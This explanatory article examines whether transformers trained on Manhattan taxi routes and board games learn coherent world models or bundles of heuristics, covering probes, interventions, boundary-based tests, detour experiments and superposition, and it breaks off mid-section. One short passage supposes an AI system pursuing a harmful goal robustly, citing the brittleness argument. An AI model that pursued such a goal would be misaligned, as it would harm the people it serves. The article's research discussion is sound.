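# Heuristic bundles versus coherent world models in trained sequence predictors

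## What separates a bundle of heuristics from a coherent world model?

A sequence predictor is a computer program that learns from many example sequences to predict the next item from the items before it. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence predictors whose items are words and fragments of words. Researchers also build much smaller ones that predict the turns of a taxi ride or the moves of a board game. These are useful because the researcher has a complete description of the world the sequences came from, such as a map of every street, and can check how much of it the predictor has recovered.

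Some researchers hold that training a network to predict sequences can produce a *coherent world model* inside it. This is an internal representation that gives each situation one consistent description, links situations by the right transitions, and drives the output. Others see a *bundle of heuristics* (some papers say "bag of heuristics"), meaning many separate rules, each right for a limited range of inputs, that together produce the output. Quanta Magazine traces the idea of an inner model of the world to a 1943 monograph by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, which predates the term "artificial intelligence", and reports that researchers still disagree about what such a model contains and how to detect one.

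Earlier systems clearly relied on heuristics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those it had trained on. In that collection, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. Inputs like those seen in training are *in distribution*, and inputs that training rarely or never contained are *out of distribution*. The shifted paddle was out of distribution, even though the change looks trivial to a person.

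### How a transformer predicts the next token

Given a sequence *s* of items, called tokens, the predictor outputs a probability for each possible next token *a*. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) write this probability as *m*(*a* | *s*) in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make the token that did come next more probable, without any reference to streets or boards. To generate a whole route, the program repeatedly runs the network, picks a token and appends it to the sequence.

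Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel: every layer reads it and adds something to it. Apart from some rescaling, the vector after layer *n* is

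*h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + (attention output) + (neuron output).

Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the latest move can include the destination named at the start of the ride. The neurons then work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and adds a contribution to the vector. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

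A world model would have to be in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for a fact such as "the taxi is at this intersection" in a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the numbers in an activation vector. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions overlap (superposition).

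### A town with nine intersections

In these studies, a world consists of states and the legal transitions between them. A state is the set of facts that determines what can happen next, such as the taxi's intersection and destination, or the pieces on a board. Each token either takes the world from one state to another or is illegal. Vafa and colleagues call a world with finitely many states and fixed rules of this kind a deterministic finite automaton, the standard term in computer science.

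An example town has three east–west streets and three north–south streets, which cross at nine intersections. Letters label the intersections from west to east and numbers from south to north, so A1 is the south-west corner and C3 is the north-east corner. Twelve two-way blocks connect neighbouring intersections. A ride is a sequence listing the origin, the destination, the moves and finally "stop". The training rides cover only three trips (A1 to C2, A1 to C3, and A2 to C3), and their drivers always go east first and then north.

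One program, the map predictor, stores the nine intersections and the twelve blocks. It keeps track of the taxi's current intersection, works out the shortest way from there to the destination, and outputs the next move, with east as its choice in a tie. The other program, the rule predictor, stores no places at all, only these rules:

- At the start, go east.
- After one east, go east again.
- After two easts, turn north.
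- After one north, stop; but on a trip from A1 to C3, go north once more and then stop.

The two programs give identical outputs at all 13 steps of the three training trips, so no test confined to those trips can distinguish them. If the block between B1 and C1 is closed, a driver going from A1 to C3 moves east to B1 and then turns north. The map predictor places the taxi at B2 and predicts east and then north, which leads to C3. The rule predictor has one north move on record for a trip from A1 to C3, so it predicts one more north move and then the end of the trip, which leaves the taxi at B3, a block short of the destination.

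| Ride | Map predictor | Rule predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to C2, streets open | E E N stop | E E N stop |
| A1 to C3, streets open | E E N N stop | E E N N stop |
| A2 to C3, streets open | E E N stop | E E N stop |
| A1 to C3, after a forced E N | E N stop, at C3 | N stop, at B3 |
| A3 to C3, an origin absent from training | E E stop, at C3 | E E N, off the edge of town |

If the town announced the closure in advance, deleting one entry from the stored grid would correct every route that used the block. The rule predictor has no entry for the block to delete. Its outputs also depend on how the taxi reached a place. On a trip from A1 to C3, "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to B2, but the rules continue north after one and east after the other.

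A fifth rule would repair the failure at B1. With enough rules, the program would get every ride in this small town right and would differ from a world model only in how it stores what it has learned. But the opposite corners alone have six shortest routes between them. The number of cases that need a rule grows much faster than the number of blocks, so training on a real city cannot cover them all.

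The rule predictor never made an illegal move on the detour, so it would have passed a test that checked only legality. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme case. In their variant of Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. With columns 1,000 disks high, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

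### Why a probe is not enough

Outputs can mislead, so researchers also examine a network's activations, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from those activations. For the town, a researcher would record the running vector at every step of many rides, label each vector with the taxi's true intersection, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier predicts the right intersection on rides it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

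Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a standard review, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to the probe being trained separately from the network, on vectors the network supplies. A powerful probe might also compute the state of the game itself rather than reading it from the network. As Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the network might hold only a compressed copy of the moves, from which a strong enough probe could work out the state.

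A probe's ability to read a quantity from a network's activations does not show that the network uses those activations to produce its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total from image patches that contained a shape, with accuracy above 90%. Yet replacing the activations of such a patch with those from an image with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the total poorly, but the same swap could change the answer from one to two. The experiment used a single network, toy images and 20 image pairs for the swaps, so it shows that this mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

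The swap is an example of an *intervention*, in which a researcher edits the activations to see whether the output changes to match the edited fact. Suppose the taxi in the town is at B2, its destination is C3, and the network's next move is east. The researcher subtracts the direction for B2 from the running vector and adds the direction for C2. If the network was using its record of position, its next move should now be north.

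*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming them with interventions or similar methods. More recent experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) support this advice. Removing the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on. So probes do find features that networks use, but mixed in with features they don't. Interventions also have weaknesses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) cites earlier findings that an edit may leave some of the targeted information in place, or may have most of its effect by damaging another property correlated with that information.

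### What it takes to have a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build these considerations into a definition. There is a world *W*, and an observation function *α* turns it into the network's input *X*. Cut the network at some layer and call the activations there *Z*, so that the part before the cut, *f*₁, takes *X* to *Z*, and the part after it, *f*₂, takes *Z* to the output *Y*. The activations contain a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, *φ*₁ from the world to *M* and *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

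*φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*.

For the taxi, *α* encodes the ride as tokens, *M* is the set of nine intersections, *φ*₁ gives the taxi's intersection, and *g* is a linear probe. The equation requires the probe's output to match the taxi's true position. Both functions must be simple, because almost any network would qualify if *g* could be arbitrarily complicated.

The basic definition includes trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can get *M* directly from the input. In the nine-intersection town, the taxi's position is a linear function of the list of moves, the easts minus the wests and the norths minus the souths. A network that only carried the list forward would therefore meet the basic definition but fail the "learned" condition. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can get *M* from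 the output either. If the network's task had been to name the intersection, finding the intersection in its activations would be unsurprising.

The remaining condition is that the model be *causal*. Knowing *M* must be enough to predict some aspect of the output, and editing *M* must change that aspect accordingly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. It had one neuron whose activation tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network produce negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it produce positive ones. The network was therefore using the model, although the model was partial because the neuron did not determine the next character.

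The definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet all of Li and colleagues' conditions without representing any streets. It also concerns the network's internals, not its performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues define success by outputs alone. Under their definition, a predictor recovers a world if, after every legal sequence, the continuations it can generate are exactly the legal ones. A complete tic-tac-toe table passes that test. A good part of the dispute over particular networks comes from this difference in definitions, and two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same network without either making an error.

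### A matter of degree, in four parts

Real networks seldom satisfy such equations exactly. Li and colleagues take an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour, with heuristics possibly explaining the rest, and they suspect that many networks are such mixtures. Mitchell thinks the same is probably true of people. She also describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can help answer. It runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, through a static map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets with moving parts), to a simulator that can handle "what if" questions. The rule predictor ranks near the bottom.

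A single scale still runs together abilities that can fail separately. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, prefer to speak of "world modeling", a set of capacities that a network can have unevenly. Their analysis suggests a division into four parts, which the town makes concrete:

- Representing the states. A network that gives B2 and B3 the same description has failed here, whatever else it gets right.
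- Representing the transitions. All nine intersections may be in order while a block is missing, or while the network has an extra one that runs north out of B3.
- Localization, which means keeping track of the current state. A network can hold a perfect grid and still lose count of the moves.
- Using all this to act. With the grid and the position both correct, a taxi may still wander legally for ever if nothing steers it towards the destination.

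Suppose a network predicts that a taxi at B3 will drive north, off the edge of town. Its internal map may include a street that does not exist, or the map may be right but the network may represent the taxi as being at B2, where driving north is legal. Both errors produce the same illegal move and the same score on a behavioural test, but they need different fixes. The first requires correcting the map, and the second requires a stronger or cleaner signal of the taxi's position.

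The answer matters for AI risk because an AI system with a harmful goal would be more dangerous if its understanding of the world remained reliable in unfamiliar conditions. According to the brittleness argument, systems whose understanding fails in those conditions are less dangerous because they could not pursue goals robustly.

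## What did detours reveal about models trained on Manhattan taxi routes?

The best-known evidence against coherent world models comes from transformers that Vafa and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Cornell trained on millions of taxi rides through Manhattan. The models gave nearly flawless directions for trips absent from their training data. The researchers suspected that the usual measure of success, the share of predicted moves that are legal, was too easy to satisfy, so they designed stricter tests.

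Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor that always predicts exactly the legal next moves has recovered the whole game, but one that is almost always right may have recovered nothing. In their variant of Connect-4 with very tall columns, even a predictor that ignores the board nearly always makes a legal move. Different states often allow the same next moves and differ only in which later moves they allow. In one pair of boards from the paper, both boards allow the same next moves. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on the first board but illegal on the second has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the two.

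### Continuations that separate two states

The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata. Two states are different exactly when some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A tester who looks far enough ahead can therefore check whether a predictor separates states that differ and merges histories that lead to the same state.

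A very small version of the stacking game has two columns, left (L) and right (R), and two rows, so four disks fill the board. On board A the first disk went left, and on board B it went right. Both columns are still open on both boards, so a test of the next move cannot distinguish them. But R R is legal from A and illegal from B, where the right column has room for only one more disk. The same holds for L R R and R L R. These three runs are the *boundary* between A and B. Each is legal from A but becomes illegal from B at its last move, and not before.

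A predictor also has a boundary, but finding it requires deciding which moves count as predicted, because a trained network gives every token, even an absurd one, some probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, which is 0.01 in their main results. The predictor's boundary between two histories is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

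Let *B*ᵂ be the true boundary between two states and *B*ᵐ the predictor's boundary between two histories that lead to them. Let *D*ᵂ be all continuations that are legal from the first state only, and *D*ᵐ all those that the predictor accepts after the first history only. Then

distinction recall = |*B*ᵂ ∩ *D*ᵐ| / |*B*ᵂ|

distinction precision = |*B*ᵐ ∩ *D*ᵂ| / |*B*ᵐ|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the predictor reproduces. Precision is the share of the predictor's own differences that are real.

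For *compression*, the tester picks two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is then empty, so the predictor makes an error if it accepts a continuation after one history but not the other. The pair scores 1 if the predictor's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a predictor for the small game has one rule: play either column, unless the last two disks both went into it. The rule is right that two disks fill a column, but it misses a column filled in two separate visits. Between A and B, the predictor gets R R right, accepting it after L and rejecting it after R. But it accepts L R R and R L R after both L and R, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1 because the one distinction it draws is real. It fails on compression because it accepts L L after L R but rejects it after R L, although both histories lead to the same board, with one disk in each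 column.

A predictor that gives each column a probability of one half accepts every continuation of every history. It scores perfectly on compression but has a recall of zero, so neither score is much use alone.

### Three kinds of taxi ride

Vafa and colleagues started with records of 15 million New York taxi rides from January to March 2014, which gave each ride's start and end points but not its route. After removing duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, they had about 3.4 million trips. They matched each start and end point to the nearest intersection on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street as two, and labeled each street with one of eight compass directions. A state is a pair of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million states.

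The researchers had to construct the routes themselves, and they did so in three ways:

- *Shortest paths.* Each trip follows the shortest route by distance. This gave 2.9 million rides for training.
- *Noisy shortest paths.* The researchers lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes again. They repeated this with 50 different sets of street lengths and got 31 million rides.
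- *Random walks.* A ride starts at a random intersection and takes random turns for a random length of up to 100. This gave 91 million rides.

The shortest-path network has 89 million parameters in 12 layers, and the other two each have 1.5 billion in 48 layers. All three follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but were trained only on rides, not text. None of the origin-destination pairs in the test rides appeared in training.

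The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their complete rides were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's rides followed the true shortest route. A table of memorised trips could not have produced these results, because every test trip was new.

| Training rides | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
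|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three trained networks passed the older tests, shown in the first two columns of results. Their legality scores round to 1.00, though no network was perfect. On the new tests, the random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but for half of the states, it failed to treat two histories leading to the same state alike. The other two networks did badly on all the new tests.

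MIT's news article on the work, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), suggests that the random-walk network probably did better because its training data was more varied. It trained on three times as many different rides as the noisy-shortest-path network, including turns that no sensible driver would take. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network learned more from random games than from championship games. Neither size nor longer training explains the random-walk network's advantage, since the two networks are equally large and the noisy-shortest-path network trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion (five passes through 1.7 billion) compared with 4.7 billion in a single pass.

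### What a perfect driver would score

The low distinction scores of the two shortest-path networks are weaker evidence against a coherent world model than they seem. Under Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network recovers the city only if it can generate every legal route, however indirect, so a driver who knows every street but always takes the shortest route would fail.

The map predictor from the nine-intersection town, whose map has no errors, is such a driver. Suppose one taxi is at C1 and another at B2, both bound for C3. Driving west twice is legal from C1 but runs off the edge of town from B2, so it belongs to the true boundary. The map predictor never drives west on these trips, so it loses recall. It drives north from C1 and east from B2. Since north is legal from both, the scoring counts its preference for north at C1 as a false difference, which lowers precision.

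The compression test does not have this flaw. The map predictor works only from the taxi's position and destination, so it gives the same output however the taxi got there and would pass every time. The scores of 0.10 and 0.05 therefore count against the two shortest-path networks, with one reservation. The histories in this test are random walks that end at the chosen intersection. The random-walk network trained on histories like these, but they are unusual input for the other two, even though the test only uses histories in which the network gave each move a probability above ε.

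### A strict test with an adjustable threshold

The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 is compatible with a very low error rate per move. Because nobody can check every continuation of a taxi ride, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one history in each pair and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The pair fails if even one token in any of the 30 falls below the threshold. With continuations of 50 moves, each pair would test 1,500 predictions. If errors were independent, a network that got about one prediction in 2,200 wrong would fail half of the pairs. Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, so this rate is only illustrative.

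The cut-off is also sharp. If a network gives a turn a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the test records a disagreement, though the two predictions are almost the same. Moving the threshold changes the random-walk network's scores a good deal:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
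| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The second row differs a little from the main result because it comes from a separate, smaller run. At a very low threshold the network accepts almost anything, so it passes the compression test but has poor recall, much like the predictor that ignores the board. Vafa and colleagues read these figures as showing that no threshold gives a coherent model. That is strictly true, because no row is perfect. But at 0.0001 the network merges histories correctly about four times in five and still separates nearly all different states, so its failure is much milder than one would think from the headline figure. No threshold works as well for the shortest-path network, which at 0.0001 scores 0.36 on compression and 0.29 on both of the other measures.

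Vafa and colleagues also replaced the threshold with rules that accept only the network's highest-ranked turns. The scores changed again, but the network trained on random walks still scored well above the others, though it did not pass every test.

### Drawing the map behind the directions

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by each network's directions. They had the network generate a ride for each of 6,400 origin-destination pairs. An algorithm then started with Manhattan's intersections and no streets, and went through the rides one move at a time. If a real street ran in the stated direction, the algorithm added it to the map. Otherwise, it added a made-up street in that direction, ending at whichever nearby intersection let the ride continue legally for longest. A made-up street could be at most half a mile long, and an intersection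 could have at most four streets leaving it, no two in the same direction.

The map for the random-walk network looks nothing like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west head east, and many streets would have to pass over others on flyovers. Even with the invented streets, Vafa and colleagues could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides (about 31%) onto the map, although only about 20% of the rides were invalid. Presumably some valid rides failed because streets invented for earlier, invalid rides had already taken up the room at an intersection. The map therefore somewhat exaggerates the number of errors.

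The trips were also harder than those in training because the researchers sampled origins and destinations from all over the city. The share of valid rides fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. When they sampled origins and destinations as in training and used 50,000 rides, more than 95% were valid, but false streets still appeared.

Random slips by a network with a perfect map do not explain the errors in the map reconstructed from its routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this by taking routes that were correct on the real map and changing the direction of one move at random in as many of them as the network got wrong. The reconstruction algorithm, which turns each wrong move into a street, drew a map from these corrupted routes that was far closer to the real Manhattan than the map it drew from the network's routes.

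The control does not rule out that a network has the right map but loses track of the taxi halfway through a ride. In a corrupted route, everything after the changed move still fits the real city, so the algorithm can usually repair the route with one false street, a block long, that leads to the intersection where the taxi really went. If a network lost track of the taxi, its later directions would be sensible for some other part of the city. To fit them in, the algorithm would have to invent a long street to that place, or several streets, and the result would look like the tangled map that the researchers got. A fairer control for this case, which Vafa and colleagues did not run, would corrupt the taxi's position on the true map and let the ride continue from the wrong place.

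### Pushing the taxi off its route

The detour test is closer to what real drivers face. The network chooses its most probable move at each step, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace that move with another legal one, and the network has to continue from the taxi's new position. In a *random* detour, they pick the replacement at random from the legal moves. In an *adversarial* detour, they pick the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. The taxi can always still reach its destination within 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that were valid, as reported in the NeurIPS conference version of the paper by Vafa and colleagues.

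| Detours | Training rides | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
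| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The network trained on random walks handles detours far better than the two trained on efficient routes. At a 10% chance of a detour, it completes every ride, while the other two almost never complete a valid one. It still succeeds on 93% of rides when the researchers replace half of its moves with the ones it rates least likely. It fails often only when they replace three moves in four, where its success rate falls to 51%. Beckmann and colleagues later repeated that hardest setting on 1,000 rides and found a success rate of 63% for the random-walk network, while the other two stayed at or near zero.

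The random-walk network probably could not handle these detours by recalling familiar routes. When half of a taxi's moves are overridden, its route is very unlikely to have appeared in training, and the network has to find a way from each new place to a destination that may now be farther off. The network must therefore have learned a usable guide to most of Manhattan, in some form. However, its training also prepared it better for detours, because random walks often turn away from their destination. For the other networks, a taxi heading the wrong way is itself out of distribution.

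### One per cent of what?

The percentages in the detour table are the chance of a detour at each move. The test rides for the shortest-path network average about 39 moves, going by the token counts in the paper. At a 1% chance per move, about 68% of rides of that length would meet no detour (0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68). At that rate, the network completed 69% of rides when detours were random and 66% when they were adversarial, so it seems to have failed on nearly every ride with at least one detour. This is a rough estimate, because ride lengths vary and the standard error on each completion figure is about five percentage points.

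The paper does not describe closing any streets, but press accounts of the test do. Keyon Vafa, the paper's lead author, told MIT that accuracy fell to 67 percent "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real world use scientists warn* repeated his words, and Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* wrote of "randomly blocking 1% of the streets". The 67 percent matches the shortest-path network's result for random detours at 1% in an earlier version of the paper. The published version gives 69%.

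In the detour test, every street stays open. The taxi is pushed onto a different legal street once, and the network may then send it back to the street it first chose. The test therefore measures whether a network can recover from an unplanned position, but not whether it could update its map. Closing 1% of the streets would instead remove about 98 of them from the map for every ride. A taxi would find the same street closed each time it came back, and a network could handle this well only if it had some way to learn of the closure and plan around it.

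Closing 1% of streets might disrupt a similar share of rides as a 1% chance of a detour at each move, since a route of 39 streets has about a one in three chance of including a closed one. At higher rates the two tests differ. With 75% of its streets closed, Manhattan would have about 2,460 streets for 4,580 intersections, too few to connect them, so no driver could complete most trips. A 75% chance of a detour at each move leaves the whole city connected, so a driver with a perfect map would still complete every trip.

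The accounts also left out the difference between the networks. MIT and Live Science both reported that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, and Quanta Magazine took the collapse as a sign that such systems learn "bags of heuristics". That reading fits the shortest-path networks reasonably well but the random-walk network much less well, because detours at rates of 1% and 10% had no measurable effect on it.

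### What the outputs leave undecided

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks' underlying world models are incoherent. All three networks clearly fall short of the paper's output-based definition of recovery, but it is an inference that the map inside the network is incoherent. The random-walk network in particular could have produced the same results with a good map and a poor record of the taxi's position.

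The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next move after two histories, but 50% when they compared complete continuations. So the network predicts the same possible turns at the point where the two histories meet, and its predictions differ only later in the ride. The cause might be a false street that the taxi reaches several blocks on, or equally the network failing to track the taxi's position as the ride gets longer.

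A good compression score can also mislead, because compression measures whether a network's predictions are consistent, not whether they are correct. Beckmann and colleagues tested a smaller network of the same kind early in training, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. It scored 0.40 on compression, not far below the fully trained random-walk network, because it made the same wrong predictions after both histories.

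In Vafa and colleagues' probe results, a simple classifier could read the taxi's true intersection from the random-walk network's activations 99% of the time, but only interventions could confirm that the network uses this information. Beckmann and colleagues carried out these interventions in 2026 and concluded that the network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it.

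## Does the taxi model lack a map, or lose its place on one?

In a September 2026 preprint, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network, using the weights that Vafa and colleagues had released. They argue that the network has an accurate map but loses its place on it, which would make the false streets and failed detours largely localization errors. To show this, they needed evidence that the network represents intersections and streets correctly, uses those representations in choosing moves, and starts to fail when its record of the taxi's position goes wrong.

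### A direction for every intersection

The researchers first built a reference vector for each intersection by averaging the network's activation vectors from many rides when the taxi was there. Subtracting the average over all positions from this vector leaves a direction specific to that intersection. To read the taxi's position from a new activation vector, they found the intersection whose average was nearest.

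On new rides, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time at layer 18 of 48. A high average could hide failures at rarely visited intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues also scored each intersection separately. The test rides visited 4,497 intersections, and for 99.6% of them the method was right on at least 90% of visits. For the worst intersection, it was right on 78% of visits.

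The directions also reflect geography. A linear formula fitted to four-fifths of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the others with an *R*² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The same procedure gave about 0.5 on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates.

### Teleporting the taxi

The researchers tested whether the network uses its record of position by editing that record. As in the example town, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's true intersection, added the direction for another, and checked whether the next move suited the new position. They call this edit *teleportation*.

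In 200 trial scenes from Manhattan, the network chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections, and never without the edit. The full test covered 4,202 intersections in 24,877 scenes. Teleportation worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of these intersections, and in every scene for 65.8%.

This is good evidence that the network uses its position record, at least in easy conditions. Every scene placed the taxi one move from its destination, right after the first move of the ride. The failures that need explaining happen much later in the ride and farther from the destination.

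Directions from a trained linear probe gave the position almost as accurately as the averages did (98.1%), but teleportation along them succeeded at most 59% of the time. A direction can therefore be good for reading a fact without being the one the network uses.

### Does it know the streets?

A map includes the connections between intersections as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests of whether the network has also learned which intersection each street leads to.

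The *steering test* puts an intersection's direction into an otherwise neutral prompt, gives the network a move, and measures which intersection's direction grows most. The correct neighbouring intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3%.

The probing test used ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass directions, a linear probe was trained to predict which intersection a move that way would reach, including moves the taxi did not take. At starting intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the right neighbour 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a control with shuffled answers.

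The network doesn't show a perfect street map on either test. The steering test may understate what the network has learned, because its prompt lacks the record of recent positions that the network normally uses. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a smaller network during training. Over the later part of training, its top-five score on the steering test fell from 59% to 32%, while its score on the probing test rose from 72% to 83%. They therefore treat a good steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network has learned the streets.

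The probing test has the opposite weakness, since it shows only that the information is available. A probe might infer some neighbours from the geographical layout even if the network has not stored the street. The latitude and longitude formula alone is probably too coarse for this, because an *R*² of 0.988 leaves a typical error of about a tenth of the spread in latitude, or several blocks in Manhattan. But the directions may contain finer local geography that a probe could use.

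The evidence on legal moves is stronger. The researchers fed each intersection's average vector through the network's own final step, and for 99.4% of intersections, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones.

### Keeping track and heading for the goal

The network tracks the taxi mainly from its own record of recent positions, which Beckmann and colleagues call the *look-back window*. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, they erased the position information at every move except the latest, and left the origin and destination intact. Their accuracy at reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. It recovered to 60.0% when they kept one past position, 91.7% with six, and 99.2% with twenty. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect.

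The network chooses among legal moves using a plane in its activations where the angle matches the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The researchers call this plane a *goal compass*. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi drove in the chosen direction, with a median error of 18° after up to 12 moves. Deleting the plane made the taxi wander, though more than 99% of its moves were still legal. On trips of 18 to 32 moves, the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, while deleting a random plane left that share at 94%.

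Following a compass is much simpler than searching for the best route. The network seems to combine detailed knowledge of places with a rough rule for choosing between streets, so it is partly a world model and partly heuristic. Training on random walks did not reward efficient routes, but the network can still produce fairly direct ones. The researchers edited a different internal direction, which controls how soon the network settles on its destination, and cut its average successful route from 3.7 times the shortest possible length to 1.3 times.

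### Why intersections interfere with one another

The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so some of the intersections' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes *interference*, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up other active features whose directions overlap with it (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that fitted five features into two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon.

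Suppose five intersections of the example town share a plane in this way, with their directions 72° apart in the order A1, B1, C1, C2, C3. The taxi is at A1, and the network produces a signal of strength 3 along A1's direction, but there is also stray activity of strength 2 along C1's. The reading along any direction is the sum of each signal's strength times the cosine of its angle to that direction. B1 is 72° from both signals, so its reading is 3 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.31 ≈ 1.5. A1's reading is 3 − 2 × 0.81 ≈ 1.4, because C1 points largely the opposite way.

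| Reading for | Five dimensions, signal 3 | Two dimensions, signal 3 | Two dimensions, signal 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (true position) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| B1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| C1 (stray activity) | 2.0 | −0.4 | −6.1 |
| C2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −7.5 |
| C3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

A1 scores much higher than the other intersections when each has its own dimension. In the shared plane, A1's signal is too weak and B1 scores higher, even though nothing in the network wrote B1. A1 scores highest again if its signal is above about 3.2.

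Superposition normally suits a fact like a taxi's position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that features that never occur together are good candidates for superposition, because the network never has to read two of them at once. A taxi is at only one intersection at a time, so features for different intersections never occur together. Superposition becomes risky when the signal for the true intersection is weak and traces of other intersections remain.

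Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network represents intersections as tightly packed directions. About 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among these directions, and the typical angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°. In a sample of ordinary positions, the true signal had a median strength between 405 and 457 on their scale, and the noise along a typical other direction was about 51. If the noise were random and independent across directions, the strongest of some 4,500 wrong readings would be about 190, which could cause errors if the signal were 200 but not if it were 430.

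### How the taxi loses its place

The signal weakens when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination. Such situations are very rare in training. A random walk ends at its destination within 100 moves, so a taxi that has made 60 is usually quite close. In rides like those in training, only 0.1% of positions come at least 60 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go.

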